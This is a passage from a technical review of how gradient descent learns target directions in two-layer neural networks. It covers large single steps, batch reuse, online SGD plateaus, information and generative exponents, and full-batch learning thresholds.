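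- m, the sum of the fitted output weights divided by √N;
- ζ, the component along the spike of the vector h, which is the sum of the neurons' random weights, each multiplied by its fitted output weight, divided by √N;
- ω, the component of h along the part of u perpendicular to the spike;
- q₁, the squared length of the part of h perpendicular to the spike;
- q₂, the mean square of the fitted output weights.

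Cui and colleagues give a closed system of equations that fixes these numbers in the proportional limit. With κ and s as independent standard Gaussians, the error is then the average of

[g(γκ + √(1 − γ²)s) − mA(κ) − B(κ)(ζκ + ωs)]² + B(κ)²(q₁ − ω²) + C(κ)²q₂.

The squared term is the mismatch between teacher and student in the plane spanned by u and the spike. The other two terms are noise that the fitted weights add from outside that plane.

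The derivation uses the replica method of statistical physics, so it is not a proof. The model also leaves out possible correlations in the neuron-specific part of the gradient. The simulations are useful evidence because Cui and colleagues ran them on real two-layer networks instead of the simplified model. With a tanh teacher at d = 3,000 and a sine teacher at d = 2,000, the measured errors lie close to the predicted curves. For the sine teacher, the networks' error after one step was below 0.064, the error of the best linear predictor. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) later proved the equivalence to spiked random features and the exact error at this largest step size, in the limit of large batches.

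Even with perfect alignment, a student with γ = 1 and equal initial output weights can only combine two functions of κ, A(κ) and κB(κ), so some error remains unless the link function is a combination of them. Starting the output weights at several different values helps, because neurons with different output weights take steps of different lengths. With V distinct values, the student generally has 2V functions to combine.

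### What a second step can reach

A single step of any size learns one direction, and only if the teacher has a linear part. Moniri and Hassani study a second step in wide networks, with learning rates η₁ = N^α₁ and η₂ = N^α₂, where both exponents are below 1/2. They keep the output weights at their random initial values. The loss is one minus the size of the correlation between labels and outputs. Its gradient is close to that of the squared error while the outputs are near zero.

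The second gradient differs from the first because the slopes σ′ have changed. Write p = v·x for the prediction that v makes as a linear estimator. Neuron i now receives its old input plus η₁μ₁aᵢp. Expanding the slope in powers of this shift gives

Δwᵢ ≈ η₂aᵢ[b₀v₀ + b₁(η₁μ₁aᵢ)v₁ + b₂(η₁μ₁aᵢ)²v₂ + …],

where v_q is the average of y p^q x over the samples in the second step, and b_q is the average of the (q + 1)th derivative of σ, divided by q!. Every term again adds a rank-one matrix to the weights. The term with v₀ has strength of order N^α₂, and each further power of p multiplies the strength by N^(α₁ − 1/2), the distance a neuron moved in the first step. The term with v_q therefore has strength of order N^(α₂ − q(1/2 − α₁)). It survives next to the initial weights if the exponent is not negative, so the number of new directions is

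⌊α₂ / (1/2 − α₁)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the activation is a polynomial of degree L, the number cannot exceed L − 1.

The table gives the strengths for two cases at N = 10,000, leaving out constants.

| Exponents | v₀ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | New directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ = 0.2, α₂ = 0.2 | 6.3 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.0016 | ⌊0.2/0.3⌋ = 0 |
| α₁ = 0.3, α₂ = 0.45 | 63 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.25 | ⌊0.45/0.2⌋ = 2 |

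When both exponents are 0.2, two steps on the same batch have the same effect on the weights as one step with learning rate η₁ + η₂. This happens whenever α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, so it happens for every α₂ if the first learning rate is constant. The order of the steps also matters. Reversing the exponents of the second case, to 0.45 and then 0.3, raises the formula's count from two to six, because the first step determines how strongly the slopes depend on p.

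The formula gives an upper limit. A term disappears if its b_q is zero, as b₁ is for any odd activation. When the division is exact, the last term's strength does not scale with N, so the formula alone does not guarantee that its spike separates from the bulk.

### Why the same batch works and a fresh one does not

New directions are useful only if they point towards the teacher. Take the cubic teacher y = z³ − 3z, with z = u·x. It has no linear part, so after the first step v has no overlap with u in the limit. But v does contain the training data. It is the average of yx, so the sample xᵢ enters it with the coefficient yᵢ/n. When the student sees xᵢ again, this contributes

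(yᵢ/n) × |xᵢ|² ≈ yᵢd/n = yᵢ/δ

to p. The other n − 1 samples contribute Gaussian noise G. The weights have not turned towards u, but each neuron's input on a training sample now depends on that sample's label.

In the second step, the neuron's slope on xᵢ therefore also depends on yᵢ. The gradient multiplies this slope by yᵢ, so the plain average of yx becomes an average of transformed labels times x, with terms such as y²x and y³x, even though the algorithm includes no explicit label transformation. The y³x term has a component along u because cubing this teacher's labels gives them a linear part.

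A fresh sample was not used to compute v, so p contains no yᵢ/δ term. For the cubic teacher, p is then noise independent of the label, so the slopes carry no information about y and the second gradient lacks a linear part, as the first does.

Moniri and Hassani turn this into exact limits for teachers that are sums of single-index functions, y = g₁(z₁) + … + g_k(z_k) + noise, with zⱼ = uⱼ·x and perpendicular target directions. Let ℒ be the linear part of the teacher, the sum of the zⱼ each multiplied by its linear coefficient. For a reused batch,

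uⱼ·v_q → E[zⱼ y (y/δ + ℒ + G)^q],

where G is an independent Gaussian with variance E[y²]/δ. For a fresh batch,

uⱼ·v_q → E[zⱼ y (ℒ + G)^q].

Here the variance of G should use the sample ratio of the first batch, which produced v. The paper prints the sample ratio of the second batch, which makes no difference if the batches are equal in size. If gⱼ has no linear part, the fresh-batch limit is zero for every q, because zⱼ then enters only through gⱼ(zⱼ), which is uncorrelated with zⱼ.

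The vector v_q does not have length one, so these limits are inner products, not overlaps. For the cubic teacher with a reused batch, the limit is zero for q = 1 and 324/δ² for q = 2, where 324 is the average of y³z. The student therefore needs step sizes that allow at least two new directions. The inner product falls as δ grows because each label has a smaller effect on v when there is more data. With unlimited data, a reused batch is no better than a fresh one.

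### Simulations in wide and narrow networks

In one test, Moniri and Hassani held n at 6,000, varied d from 600 to 12,000 and averaged u·v₂ over 100 trials at each size. The averages closely followed 324/δ². In a larger test, with α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, they gave a second step to the tanh network whose first step had produced a spike without alignment. When the second step reused the first batch, the weight matrix had two outlying singular values. The leading singular vector was still the uninformative v, but the next one aligned with u. With a fresh batch, no singular vector aligned with u.

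The formula allows two new directions in this test, for a total of three outliers. Only two outliers appeared because tanh is odd, which removes the term with v₁. The term with v₂ has the exponent 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0, which is the borderline case, so the count of directions alone does not determine whether this term produces an outlier. The simulation suggests that it does.

The alignment between v₂ and u is modest but above chance. With δ = 2.86 in this test, the inner product u·v₂ is 324/2.86² ≈ 40. The squared length of v₂ comes mostly from samples paired with themselves, as it did for noisy v, and this contribution gives v₂ a length of about 250. The overlap of v₂ with u is therefore about 0.16, compared with a chance level below 0.01. This estimate is rough because a few extreme labels dominate the length.

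Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, had already found the effect in narrow networks and named it hidden progress. In a narrow network every neuron can move a distance of order one, so the slopes can depend strongly on the labels even if the step size doesn't grow with N. They prove that, for suitable activations and step sizes, two steps on the same batch of n = δd samples give an overlap that stays above zero for any target direction that becomes linearly visible after some polynomial transformation of the labels. This disproved a conjecture that, for a single-index teacher with information exponent ℓ above 2, reusing data could lower the required sample size only to about d^(ℓ/2).

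Their simulations used a single ReLU neuron with d = 5,000 and n = 3d, averaged over 32 runs. With a tanh teacher, both fresh and reused batches gave a positive overlap. With the cubic teacher, only the reused batch gave a positive overlap, after two steps. With the degree-four Hermite polynomial, neither method learned anything, because the polynomial is even and so every transformation of its labels is also even and uncorrelated with z.

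Other symmetries cause the same problem. If the teacher is a sum of two identical neurons, g(z₁) + g(z₂), swapping the two directions leaves the labels unchanged. In the simulations of Dandi and colleagues, the student learned the sum u₁ + u₂ but nothing along the difference u₁ − u₂, so it could not distinguish the teacher's neurons. Steps on fresh batches can still learn new directions for some teachers. If the teacher is z₁ + z₁z₂, the first step learns u₁. Once the neurons respond to z₁, the product z₁z₂ gives the second step a linear signal along u₂, even on new data. This cannot happen in the fresh-batch limit of Moniri and Hassani because their teachers contain no products of different directions.

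### How far the results reach

All of these theorems assume that the output weights stay fixed while the first layer trains. This simplifies the gradient, because each neuron's step is its fixed aᵢ times a few shared vectors. In ordinary training, both layers change together. The theorems also cover only a number of steps that does not grow with d. They therefore rule out learning an even teacher in a fixed number of steps from a random start with n proportional to d, but leave open whether gradient descent eventually learns one.

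The step sizes in wide networks also need tuning to the width N. The two-step theory covers step sizes that grow as a power of N with an exponent below 1/2. At 1/2, the neglected part of the gradient becomes as large as the initial weights. The exponent can't be determined from a single trained network. At N = 20,000, for example, a step size of 52 is both N^0.4 and 0.37√N, and these two scalings lead to different limits.

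## How does alignment grow when every sample is new?

Online (one-pass) training takes many small gradient steps instead of a few large ones and uses a new sample for each. The number of steps then equals n, so the sample ratio δ = n/d also measures training time. The weights are always independent of the next sample, so training cannot gain from reusing batches.

### From thousands of weights to fifteen numbers

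Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, reduced the online training of a narrow network to a short list of differential equations. Their student adds up N neurons, f(x) = σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(w_N·x), with an S-shaped activation σ(z) = erf(z/√2). The teacher has the same form, with k perpendicular target directions u₁, …, u_k. Write hᵢ = wᵢ·x for the input to a student neuron, zⱼ = uⱼ·x for the input to a teacher neuron, and e = y − f(x) for the error on the current sample. One step changes the weights by

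Δwᵢ = (η/d) e σ′(hᵢ) x.

Taking the inner product with uⱼ shows that Mᵢⱼ = wᵢ·uⱼ changes by (η/d) e σ′(hᵢ) zⱼ. Each change is tiny, and over d steps the random parts average out. In the limit of large d,

dMᵢⱼ/dδ = η E[e σ′(hᵢ) zⱼ].

The same calculation for the products between student neurons, Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ, gives

dQᵢⱼ/dδ = η E[e σ′(hᵢ) hⱼ + e σ′(hⱼ) hᵢ] + η² E[e² σ′(hᵢ) σ′(hⱼ)].

The η² term comes from multiplying two weight changes. This product contains |x|², which is close to d and cancels one of the two factors of 1/d.

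These equations depend on the weights only through M and Q, because the expectations involve only the hᵢ and zⱼ, which are jointly Gaussian with covariances given by M and Q. For the erf activation, every expectation has a closed formula. With three neurons in each network, M has nine values and Q has six, so fifteen numbers describe the learning whether d is a thousand or a million. The overlap of neuron i with target direction j is Mᵢⱼ/√Qᵢᵢ, because the neurons do not have length one.

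### The plateau and the moment of specialisation

Saad and Solla solved the equations for N = k = 3 and η = 0.1. The three student neurons soon became alike, and the loss then stayed nearly constant for a long time. For a small learning rate, this plateau is a fixed point of the equations at

Mᵢⱼ = 1/√(k(2k − 1)) and Qᵢⱼ = 1/(2k − 1) for all i and j.

With k = 3 these are 0.26 and 0.20. Every neuron points along the sum of the target directions, so its overlap with each of them is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. The loss, defined as half the mean squared error, is 0.020, compared with 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero. The student has removed 96% of the error and its overlaps are far above chance, but no neuron has learned a particular teacher neuron. (At η = 0.1 the neurons also have a component outside the target directions, which makes the plateau's loss somewhat higher.)

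The fixed point is unstable. Suppose one neuron has a slightly larger M with one target direction than with the others. This excess grows like exp(ηδ/τ), where

τ = (π/2k) √(2k − 1) (2k + 1)^(3/2),

while the neuron's other values of M shrink to compensate. To first order the loss does not change, so the loss curve stays flat while the neurons begin to specialise. For k = 3, τ is 21.7. At η = 0.1, the excess therefore grows by a factor of e for every 217 samples per input dimension. An initial excess of 0.01, the chance level at d = 10,000, needs about 4.6 such factors to reach order one, or roughly 1,000 samples per dimension.

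Saad and Solla's plateau is longer than this because they started M between 0 and 10⁻¹², which would be the chance level for d = 10²⁴. Their plot shows the stages of learning correctly but exaggerates how long a network of ordinary size would stay on the plateau.

Once specialisation is under way, each neuron's overlap with one target direction tends to 1 and its other overlaps tend to 0. This convergence is exponential if the learning rate η is below roughly 5.4/k. Above that limit, the student never reaches the perfect solution. A student with fewer neurons than the teacher does not reach the perfect solution at any learning rate, and each of its neurons keeps an inner product of about 1/N with the target directions that no neuron has aligned with.

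### One neuron looking for one direction

A single neuron has no symmetry with other neurons to break, yet it too can wait a long time before it aligns. The delay comes from the weak signal near R = 0, where R is the overlap with the target direction u. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath analyse a neuron that returns to length one after every step. If student and teacher have the same link function, the expected squared loss is

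2α₁²(1 − R) + 2α₂²(1 − R²) + 2α₃²(1 − R³) + …

If s is the information exponent, the slope of the loss near R = 0 is proportional to R^(s−1). The neuron can move only along the sphere, and the part of u that is tangent to the sphere has squared length 1 − R². With time measured as t = ηδ, the overlap roughly follows

dR/dt = c R^(s−1) (1 − R²),

where c = 2sα_s². For s = 1 the neuron starts moving at full speed. For s = 3 and a starting overlap of 0.01, its initial speed is 10,000 times lower.

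This equation gives the time t, but the number of samples n = dt/η also depends on how large η can be. Each step adds a random vector of length about η/√d, nearly perpendicular to u. Scaling the neuron back to length one then shrinks R by about η²R/(2d), while the signal raises it by cηR^(s−1)/d. The signal is larger only if η is below about R^(s−2), leaving out constants. For s = 1 and s = 2, a constant η satisfies this. For s ≥ 3 and a start at R = 1/√d, η must be as small as d^(−(s−2)/2). The equation also needs a time of about d^((s−2)/2) to leave the starting region. Together these give

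n ≈ d × d^((s−2)/2) × d^((s−2)/2) = d^(s−1).

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath prove that the thresholds are d for s = 1, d log d for s = 2 and d^(s−1) for s ≥ 3. The overlap stays near zero throughout the run with far fewer samples and tends to 1 with somewhat more. The proof that it tends to 1 requires an extra factor of log d samples for s = 2 and (log d)² for s ≥ 3, and it assumes a start with R ≥ 0, which holds for half of all random starts. For s ≥ 3, the proof that far fewer samples are not enough covers only step sizes up to order 1/√δ.

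The table applies these results to d = 10,000, where the starting overlap is about 0.01. The values in the last two columns come from solving the equation with c = 1.

| Information exponent s | Order of n | n at d = 10,000 | Time from R = 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from R = 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 10,000 | 0.54 | 2.1 |
| 2 | d log d | 92,000 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | d² | 100 million | 99 | 3.1 |
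| 4 | d³ | 1 trillion | 5,000 | 4.0 |

The last stretch takes about the same time in every row, so the rows differ almost entirely in how long the search takes. For s = 3, raising the overlap from 0.01 to 0.02 takes half of the search. For any s ≥ 2, the share of samples that the neuron uses after the search tends to zero as d grows. Noise and signal are similar in size during the search, but afterwards the overlap closely follows the noise-free equation.

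In this example, the link function z³ − 3z therefore needs about 100 million samples, while z³, which has a linear Hermite component, needs about 10,000.

### Extra neurons shorten the search only a little

In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student with more neurons than the teacher finds the target directions sooner when activations are quadratic. Their teacher averages (uⱼ·x)² over k perpendicular directions, and their student averages (wᵢ·x)² over N neurons. Both N and k stay fixed as d grows, so equations of the Saad–Solla type apply.

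The neurons begin with length one and almost no overlap with the teacher. At a small learning rate, their squared lengths first settle at N/(N + 2), which lowers the loss without any alignment. For N = 6 and k = 3, for example, the mean squared error falls from 1.00 to 0.92. The student then reaches a plateau where, with t = ηδ,

dMᵢⱼ/dt = 8Mᵢⱼ/(Nk).

Each M grows exponentially and independently of the others until some of them reach order one. This is the same kind of growth as in the single-neuron equation with s = 2. In the example, growth from 0.01 takes t ≈ 10, or about 1,000 samples per input dimension at η = 0.01.

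The growth rate falls as N grows because the student divides its output by N, but a larger learning rate can offset this. Extra neurons then help only because the largest of many random starting overlaps is higher, and the neuron with that overlap escapes first. This benefit is small because the escape time depends only on the logarithm of the starting overlap. At d = 10,000 and k = 3, going from 3 to 30 neurons shortens the escape time by only about a tenth, if the learning rate grows in proportion to N.

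Bocchi and colleagues compared the equations with ten simulated runs at N = 6, k = 3, d = 10,000 and η = 0.01. The predicted overlaps, neuron lengths and errors closely matched the runs' averages. The equations started from the same random overlaps as the simulations, so the test confirms the dynamics from known starting overlaps. Without them, one can predict the escape time only approximately.

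The final overlaps also depend on the initial weights. Rotating a quadratic student's neurons gives a continuous family of perfect solutions, and training converges to the one closest to the initial weights.

### Wide quadratic networks learn the strongest directions first

When the number of teacher directions grows with d, a fixed list of overlaps no longer describes the learning. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues solve this case for quadratic networks whose teacher directions have different strengths. Their teacher is the sum of λⱼ((uⱼ·x)² − 1) over k perpendicular directions uⱼ, divided by Λ = √(λ₁² + … + λ_k²). The strengths follow the power law λⱼ = j^(−p), and k grows as a power of d with exponent below 1.

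They measure alignment by the squared length Aⱼ of the projection of uⱼ onto the space spanned by the student's weights. Let G be the k × k matrix with these values on its diagonal and the inner products between the projections of different directions elsewhere. If L is the diagonal matrix of strengths, training on the expected loss with infinitesimally small steps gives

dG/dt = (LG + GL − 2GLG)/(2Λ√N).

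This is a matrix Riccati equation, a type with a known closed solution. If G starts diagonal, it stays diagonal and each direction follows its own equation:

dAⱼ/dt = λⱼAⱼ(1 − Aⱼ)/(Λ√N).

The single-neuron equation with s = 2 also takes this form when written for R². From a random start, Aⱼ begins at about N/d and reaches ½ after a time of about Λ√N log(d/N)/λⱼ, which is ten times as long for a direction with a tenth of the strength.

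A random G is not diagonal, and the directions can interfere with one another. In an example with two directions at d = 1,024, the alignment with the weaker one did not rise steadily. To handle this, the proof places the random start between two diagonal ones. A larger starting matrix always leads to a larger matrix later, so the solution from the random start stays between two solutions that have the same limit.

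In that limit, each Aⱼ jumps from 0 to 1 at its own time, but these jumps sharpen only logarithmically as d grows. With d = 10,000 and N = 10, a direction takes 4.7 units of time to go from chance to Aⱼ = 0.1 and almost as long, another 4.4 units, to reach 0.9.

Adding up many such rises produces a smooth loss curve. With time in units of Λ√N log(d/N), the student has learned the directions with j^p below t, or about the first t^(1/p). The loss is the sum of the squared strengths that remain. For p above ½ this gives

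loss ≈ t^(−(2p−1)/p) + N^(−(2p−1)),

up to constants. For p = 1 it is about 1/t + 1/N. After ten directions about 6% of the loss remains, and after a hundred about 0.6%. For p below ½ the strengths decline so slowly that the student needs a number of neurons proportional to k to reduce the loss substantially.

Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues extend the result to online training that keeps the student's weight vectors perpendicular and of length one, then fits their scale on new samples. Up to powers of log d, this training needs about d samples when p is above ½ and dk^(1+p) when p is below ½. They conjecture that dk samples would be enough when p is below ½. With a hundred equally strong directions (p = 0) and d = 10,000, the proven bound is on the order of a million samples, while a network in the lazy regime needs d², or 100 million.

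Their simulation used d = 3,200, k = 2,400, p = 1 and ordinary online training with d new samples per step. The loss fell as a power law, which suggests that the result does not depend on the special algorithm. But the plot shows only the loss, so it does not test the predicted times at which individual directions align.

### Wide networks with other activations

Zhou and colleagues study a teacher and student of equal width N = ψd with any activation and all output weights equal. The weight vectors have length about one, so Mᵢⱼ is practically the overlap itself. They summarise the overlaps by sums of powers. Let M_p be the sum of Mᵢⱼ^p over all student–teacher pairs, divided by N, and let S_p and T_p be the same sums for pairs of student neurons and pairs of teacher neurons. The expected squared loss is exactly

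α₁²(T₁ − 2M₁ + S₁) + α₂²(T₂ − 2M₂ + S₂) + …,

where the αₚ are now the Hermite coefficients of the activation.

The linear part changes first. For each new sample, M₁ increases by (2ηα₁²/d)(T₁ − M₁), which gives

M₁ ≈ T₁(1 − exp(−2ηα₁²δ)).

This takes of order d/η samples. The quadratic part takes of order d²/η. Its changes per sample are

- for M₂: (8ηα₂²/d²) [T₂ − S₂ + M₂(S₂ − M₂)/ψ];
- for S₂: (16ηα₂²/d²) [2(M₂ − S₂) + (M₂ + T₂ − 2S₂)/ψ + S₂(S₂ − M₂)/ψ].

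Zhou and colleagues derive the second pair of equations by assuming that the overlaps remain jointly Gaussian, as they are at the start. In simulations with N = 400 and d = 100, the predicted loss closely followed the measured loss for ReLU, ELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and tanh until the loss reached a plateau.

Individual neurons hardly align during these two stages. M₂ rises from ψ to 1 + ψ, so the average squared overlap rises from 1/d to 1/d + 1/N. In the simulated network, the typical overlap rises only from 0.100 to 0.112 while the student learns the teacher's entire linear and quadratic parts. The student has learned the teacher's weights only up to a rotation, and the plateau lasts until individual neurons align with individual teacher directions.

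What drives this specialisation is the first non-zero Hermite term of degree 3 or more. Its degree r is 3 for tanh and ELU and 4 for ReLU. The largest overlap R of a student neuron grows per sample by about

(2rηα_r²/(Nd)) R^(r−1).

This is the single-neuron law near R = 0 with r in place of s, slowed by a factor of N because each neuron contributes only a small part of the output. The starting value is slightly better than chance, about √(2 log N/d), because each neuron can specialise towards whichever of the N teacher neurons it happens to be closest to. Integrating from there gives a specialisation time of order

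N^(1+r/2) / (ηα_r²(log N)^((r−2)/2)).

If we ignore the logarithm, doubling both N and d multiplies the time by 5.7 for r = 3 and by 8 for r = 4. Zhou and colleagues measured the onset of specialisation for r from 3 to 6 in networks up to N = d = 560, with η = 0.1, and the times followed the formula. Since the formula leaves out a constant factor, the comparison tests how the time scales with size but not its absolute value.

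The agreement is surprising because the formula ignores sampling noise. The argument that limited η for a single neuron suggests that η should shrink as the network grows, which would raise the time to about N^r. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call quadratic shielding. When noise disturbs the linear and quadratic parts that the student has already learned, training quickly corrects them, which removes most of the noise that would otherwise build up in the overlaps. They checked this by training 16 copies of a student from the same weights on different samples. The copies' overlaps drifted apart at the full rate at first, then much more slowly once the quadratic part had time to recover. The calculation still assumes that training holds the student's linear and quadratic parts exactly in place.

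The activation determines which overlaps the neurons reach. With tanh or ELU, the matched overlaps tend to 1. Above degree one, ReLU has only even Hermite terms, so a neuron may settle at an overlap of 1 or −1. Because the output weights are fixed, neurons at −1 leave the student with an error it cannot remove.

Zhou and colleagues have no closed equations for the moment of specialisation itself, but they do for a student that starts part-way towards the teacher. In this experiment the initial weights are the teacher's weights plus random noise of half their size, with ELU, d = 50, N = 200 and η = 0.1. Each student neuron has one matched teacher neuron, and all the matched overlaps share a common value R. It changes per sample by 2η/(Nd) times

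α₁²[T₁ − M₁ − R(M₁ − S₁)] + 2α₂²R(S₂ − M₂) + 3α₃²R²(1 − R²) + 4α₄²R³(1 − R²) + …

The first two terms vanish once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts. The remaining terms have the single-neuron form, R^(s−1)(1 − R²), with one term for each higher degree s. Together with the equations for M₁, S₁, M₂ and S₂, this equation forms a closed system in five variables, and its solution reproduced the simulated curves throughout training.

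The test is easier than it may seem from Zhou and colleagues' description of the initial alignment as small but finite. Noise half the teacher's size gives a starting overlap of 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89, so the experiment checks the final rise from 0.89 to 1. The network is also so small that the largest of 200 chance overlaps is about 0.4.

In general, a few variables are not enough to close the equations. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) studies the attention matrices that transformers use to compare pieces of text, when the rank of the matrix S = WWᵀ grows with d. The expected loss depends on a finite set of averages over products of two such matrices. But the change in these averages depends on products of three matrices, the change in those on products of four, and so on without end. Xu and colleagues prove that cutting off this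 hierarchy gives an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of levels kept. Under a mild condition, online training reaches weak recovery in about d² log d samples. This matches the law for s = 2 with d replaced by the number of weights, which is of order d².

### Directions can align before the loss falls

In the quadratic networks of Bocchi and colleagues, the loss first falls without alignment. With very small initial weights, the directions can instead align while the loss stays at its starting value, which is known as silent alignment. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, derive this effect exactly for a wide linear network with vector output, f(x) = BWᵀx, where W holds the input weights of N = ψd neurons, with ψ < 1, and B holds their output weights.

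The analysis assumes gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, on a fixed dataset whose inputs have the identity as their second-moment matrix. The training dynamics then depend on the data only through C, the average of yxᵀ. With unlimited Gaussian data and a linear teacher, C equals the teacher's matrix, so the same equations describe online training at a small learning rate. If the data are limited and noisy, C also contains noise, so alignment with C is not the same as alignment with the teacher.

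Training begins with B = 0 and with perpendicular columns of length √(2ρ) in W, where ρ is small. While all the weights are tiny, the equations are linear:

dW/dt = CᵀB and dB/dt = CW.

Along a singular direction of C with singular value σ, the input weights grow like cosh(σt) and the output weights like sinh(σt). Directions with larger σ grow faster, so the input subspace that the student uses rotates towards them. The output is a product of two small matrices and remains of order ρ.

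Suppose that C has k non-zero singular values, with k below N. The theorem of Martin and colleagues then implies that the squared projection of the target directions onto the learned space, averaged over those directions, is the average of

ψb cosh²(σt) / (1 − ψ + ψb cosh²(σt)).

At each time t, b takes the value that makes this expression average to ψ over all d singular directions, including those with σ = 0. For example, suppose ψ = 0.75, k = 0.55d and the non-zero singular values are all close to 1. The average squared projection starts at its chance level of 0.75 and reaches 0.82 at t = 1, 0.94 at t = 2 and 0.99 at t = 3. None of these values depends on ρ when ρ is small.

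The loss does depend on ρ. The output along a direction grows like ρe^(2σt), so it reaches order one only at

t = log(1/ρ)/(2σ).

With ρ = 10⁻⁸ and σ = 1 this is 9.2, long after the directions have aligned. If the singular values differ, the student learns the largest first, and the remaining loss is the sum of the squared singular values it has not yet learned. Wide quadratic networks learn in the same order, but here the alignment is already complete when the loss begins to fall.

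Simulations at d = 500, with ψ = 0.75 and k = 0.55d, show both stages. As ρ decreased, the measured alignment curves approached the predicted curve on the ordinary time scale, but the loss curves approached their predicted curve only after Martin and colleagues divided time by log(1/ρ). Alignment is much slower when the student has fewer neurons than there are target directions. The squared distance between the learned space and its final position shrinks like 1/t instead of exponentially, because the student can learn only some of the target directions and the competing ones have almost equal strength.

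Narrow ReLU networks learn in a similar order. Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, prove that, from a very small initialization, each student neuron first turns towards its nearest teacher neuron while its length stays small. The neurons then grow and the loss falls, eventually at least as fast as the inverse cube of the number of steps. The proof uses the expected loss and assumes that every student neuron already overlaps substantially with exactly one teacher neuron, so it does not cover the search that takes most of the time when s is 2 or more.

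## How much data does full-batch gradient descent need to align?

A student that sees each sample only once needs about d log d samples to find the target direction behind the labels y = z². Full-batch gradient descent instead uses the same n = δd samples at every step. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculate the threshold δ_NN that δ must exceed for the student to find the target direction, when its width N stays fixed while n and d grow.

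The student is an average of N neurons, f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). The weight vectors wᵢ start as random unit vectors and are trained, while the output weights aᵢ and offsets bᵢ stay fixed. As before, zⱼ = uⱼ·x is the projection of the input on the jth target direction.

### Easy and hard directions

With a single target direction u and z = u·x, the direction is easy if E[z | y], the average of z among samples with the same label, is nonzero for some labels. A suitable transformation of the labels then has a linear part, and the average of the transformed label times x has a positive overlap with u at any δ > 0. The direction is hard if E[z | y] = 0 for every label, as in the standard example y = z², where z and −z produce the same label.

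When the teacher has several directions, Montanari and Wang call a group of them hard if the projections onto them average to zero given the label and all the other projections. Suppose the teacher is symmetric in two variables, g(z₁, z₂) = g(z₂, z₁). Swapping z₁ and z₂ changes neither the label nor the sum z₁ + z₂, but it reverses the sign of z₁ − z₂. For any given label and sum, each difference is therefore as likely as its negative, so the direction u₁ − u₂ is hard. The direction u₁ + u₂ is easy for most such functions, though not for z₁² + z₂². The same symmetry kept the student network studied by Dandi and colleagues from distinguishing two identical teacher neurons.

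The generative exponent measures how hard a single direction is to learn. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024), which introduced it, shows that it equals the lowest positive degree at which the Hermite polynomial of z has a non-zero average given the label y. That average, as a function of y, is the label transformation that achieves the exponent. An easy direction has exponent 1. For y = z² the exponent is 2, because E[z | y] = 0 but E[z² − 1 | y] = y − 1.

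The definition also covers labels whose average does not depend on z. If y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero for every z, so the information exponent is infinite. But |y| tends to be large when |z| is large, so the generative exponent is 2.

"Hard" problems can still be computationally feasible. Efficient methods need a number of samples proportional to d when the generative exponent is 2, and of order d² when it is 4. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) describes exponents above 2 as occurring mostly in fine-tuned examples.

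### Why a fixed number of steps is not enough

Each gradient step adds to a neuron's weights an average of x times a factor that depends on the label and the student's outputs. The change along a hard direction u is therefore the average of that factor times z. At the start, the neurons have no overlap with u, so their inputs carry no information about z and the factor depends on z only through the label. Since E[z | y] = 0, the average is zero.

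After the first step, the neurons' inputs on the training samples also depend on the labels, through the same effect that makes a second step on a reused batch informative. But these inputs still contain no information about z beyond what the label contains, so the argument applies again at the next step. Montanari and Wang use induction to prove that the overlap with every hard direction tends to zero after any fixed number of steps, and that combining the weights from different steps, coordinate by coordinate, cannot recover the direction either.

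The proof uses dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the training run with two random processes. One describes a typical coordinate of the weights, and the other describes the neurons' inputs on a typical training sample. Each input is the sum of a Gaussian term and a memory term, which comes from earlier steps that used the same sample and has strength proportional to 1/δ. The equations grow with the number of steps and neurons but not with d, so a computer can solve them step by step.

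At finite d, the overlap is of order 1/√d instead of exactly zero, and later steps can amplify it. As in the search on fresh data with information exponent 2, this takes time proportional to log d, so no fixed number of steps is enough as d → ∞.

### A downhill direction in the Hessian

Early training fits the easy directions. It also overfits slightly, because each sample's label leaks into the weights. The gradient then becomes small, and the next movement depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The loss curves downwards along an eigenvector of the Hessian with a negative eigenvalue. If that eigenvector overlaps with u, moving along it amplifies the weights' small chance overlap with u.

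For one neuron with input h = w·x, the Hessian is the average over the samples of Dxxᵀ, where

D = ℓ″σ′(h)² + ℓ′σ″(h).

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the student's output. With unlimited data, the curvature is E[Dz²] along u and E[D] along a direction unrelated to the teacher or the student. For y = z², E[Dz²] is lower than E[D] if σ″ is positive, because D tends to be lower on samples where z² is large. These samples have large labels, and the student's output on them is usually too small, which makes ℓ′ negative and lowers D.

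With limited data the eigenvalues spread into a bulk, which can hide this difference. Let χ(λ) be the average of 1/(x − λ) over the bulk eigenvalues x, for a point λ below the bulk. Montanari and Wang show that it solves

λ = −1/χ + E[δD/(δ + Dχ)].

With one hard direction, a spike with an eigenvector that correlates with u sits at the solution λ of

λ = E[δDz²/(δ + Dχ(λ))],

provided that a solution exists below both zero and the bulk. The expectations run over the distribution of D and z on the training samples after t steps, which the mean-field equations supply. The fraction δ/(δ + Dχ) corrects for each sample's influence on the eigenvector and tends to 1 as δ grows. With several hard directions, a determinant replaces the single equation.

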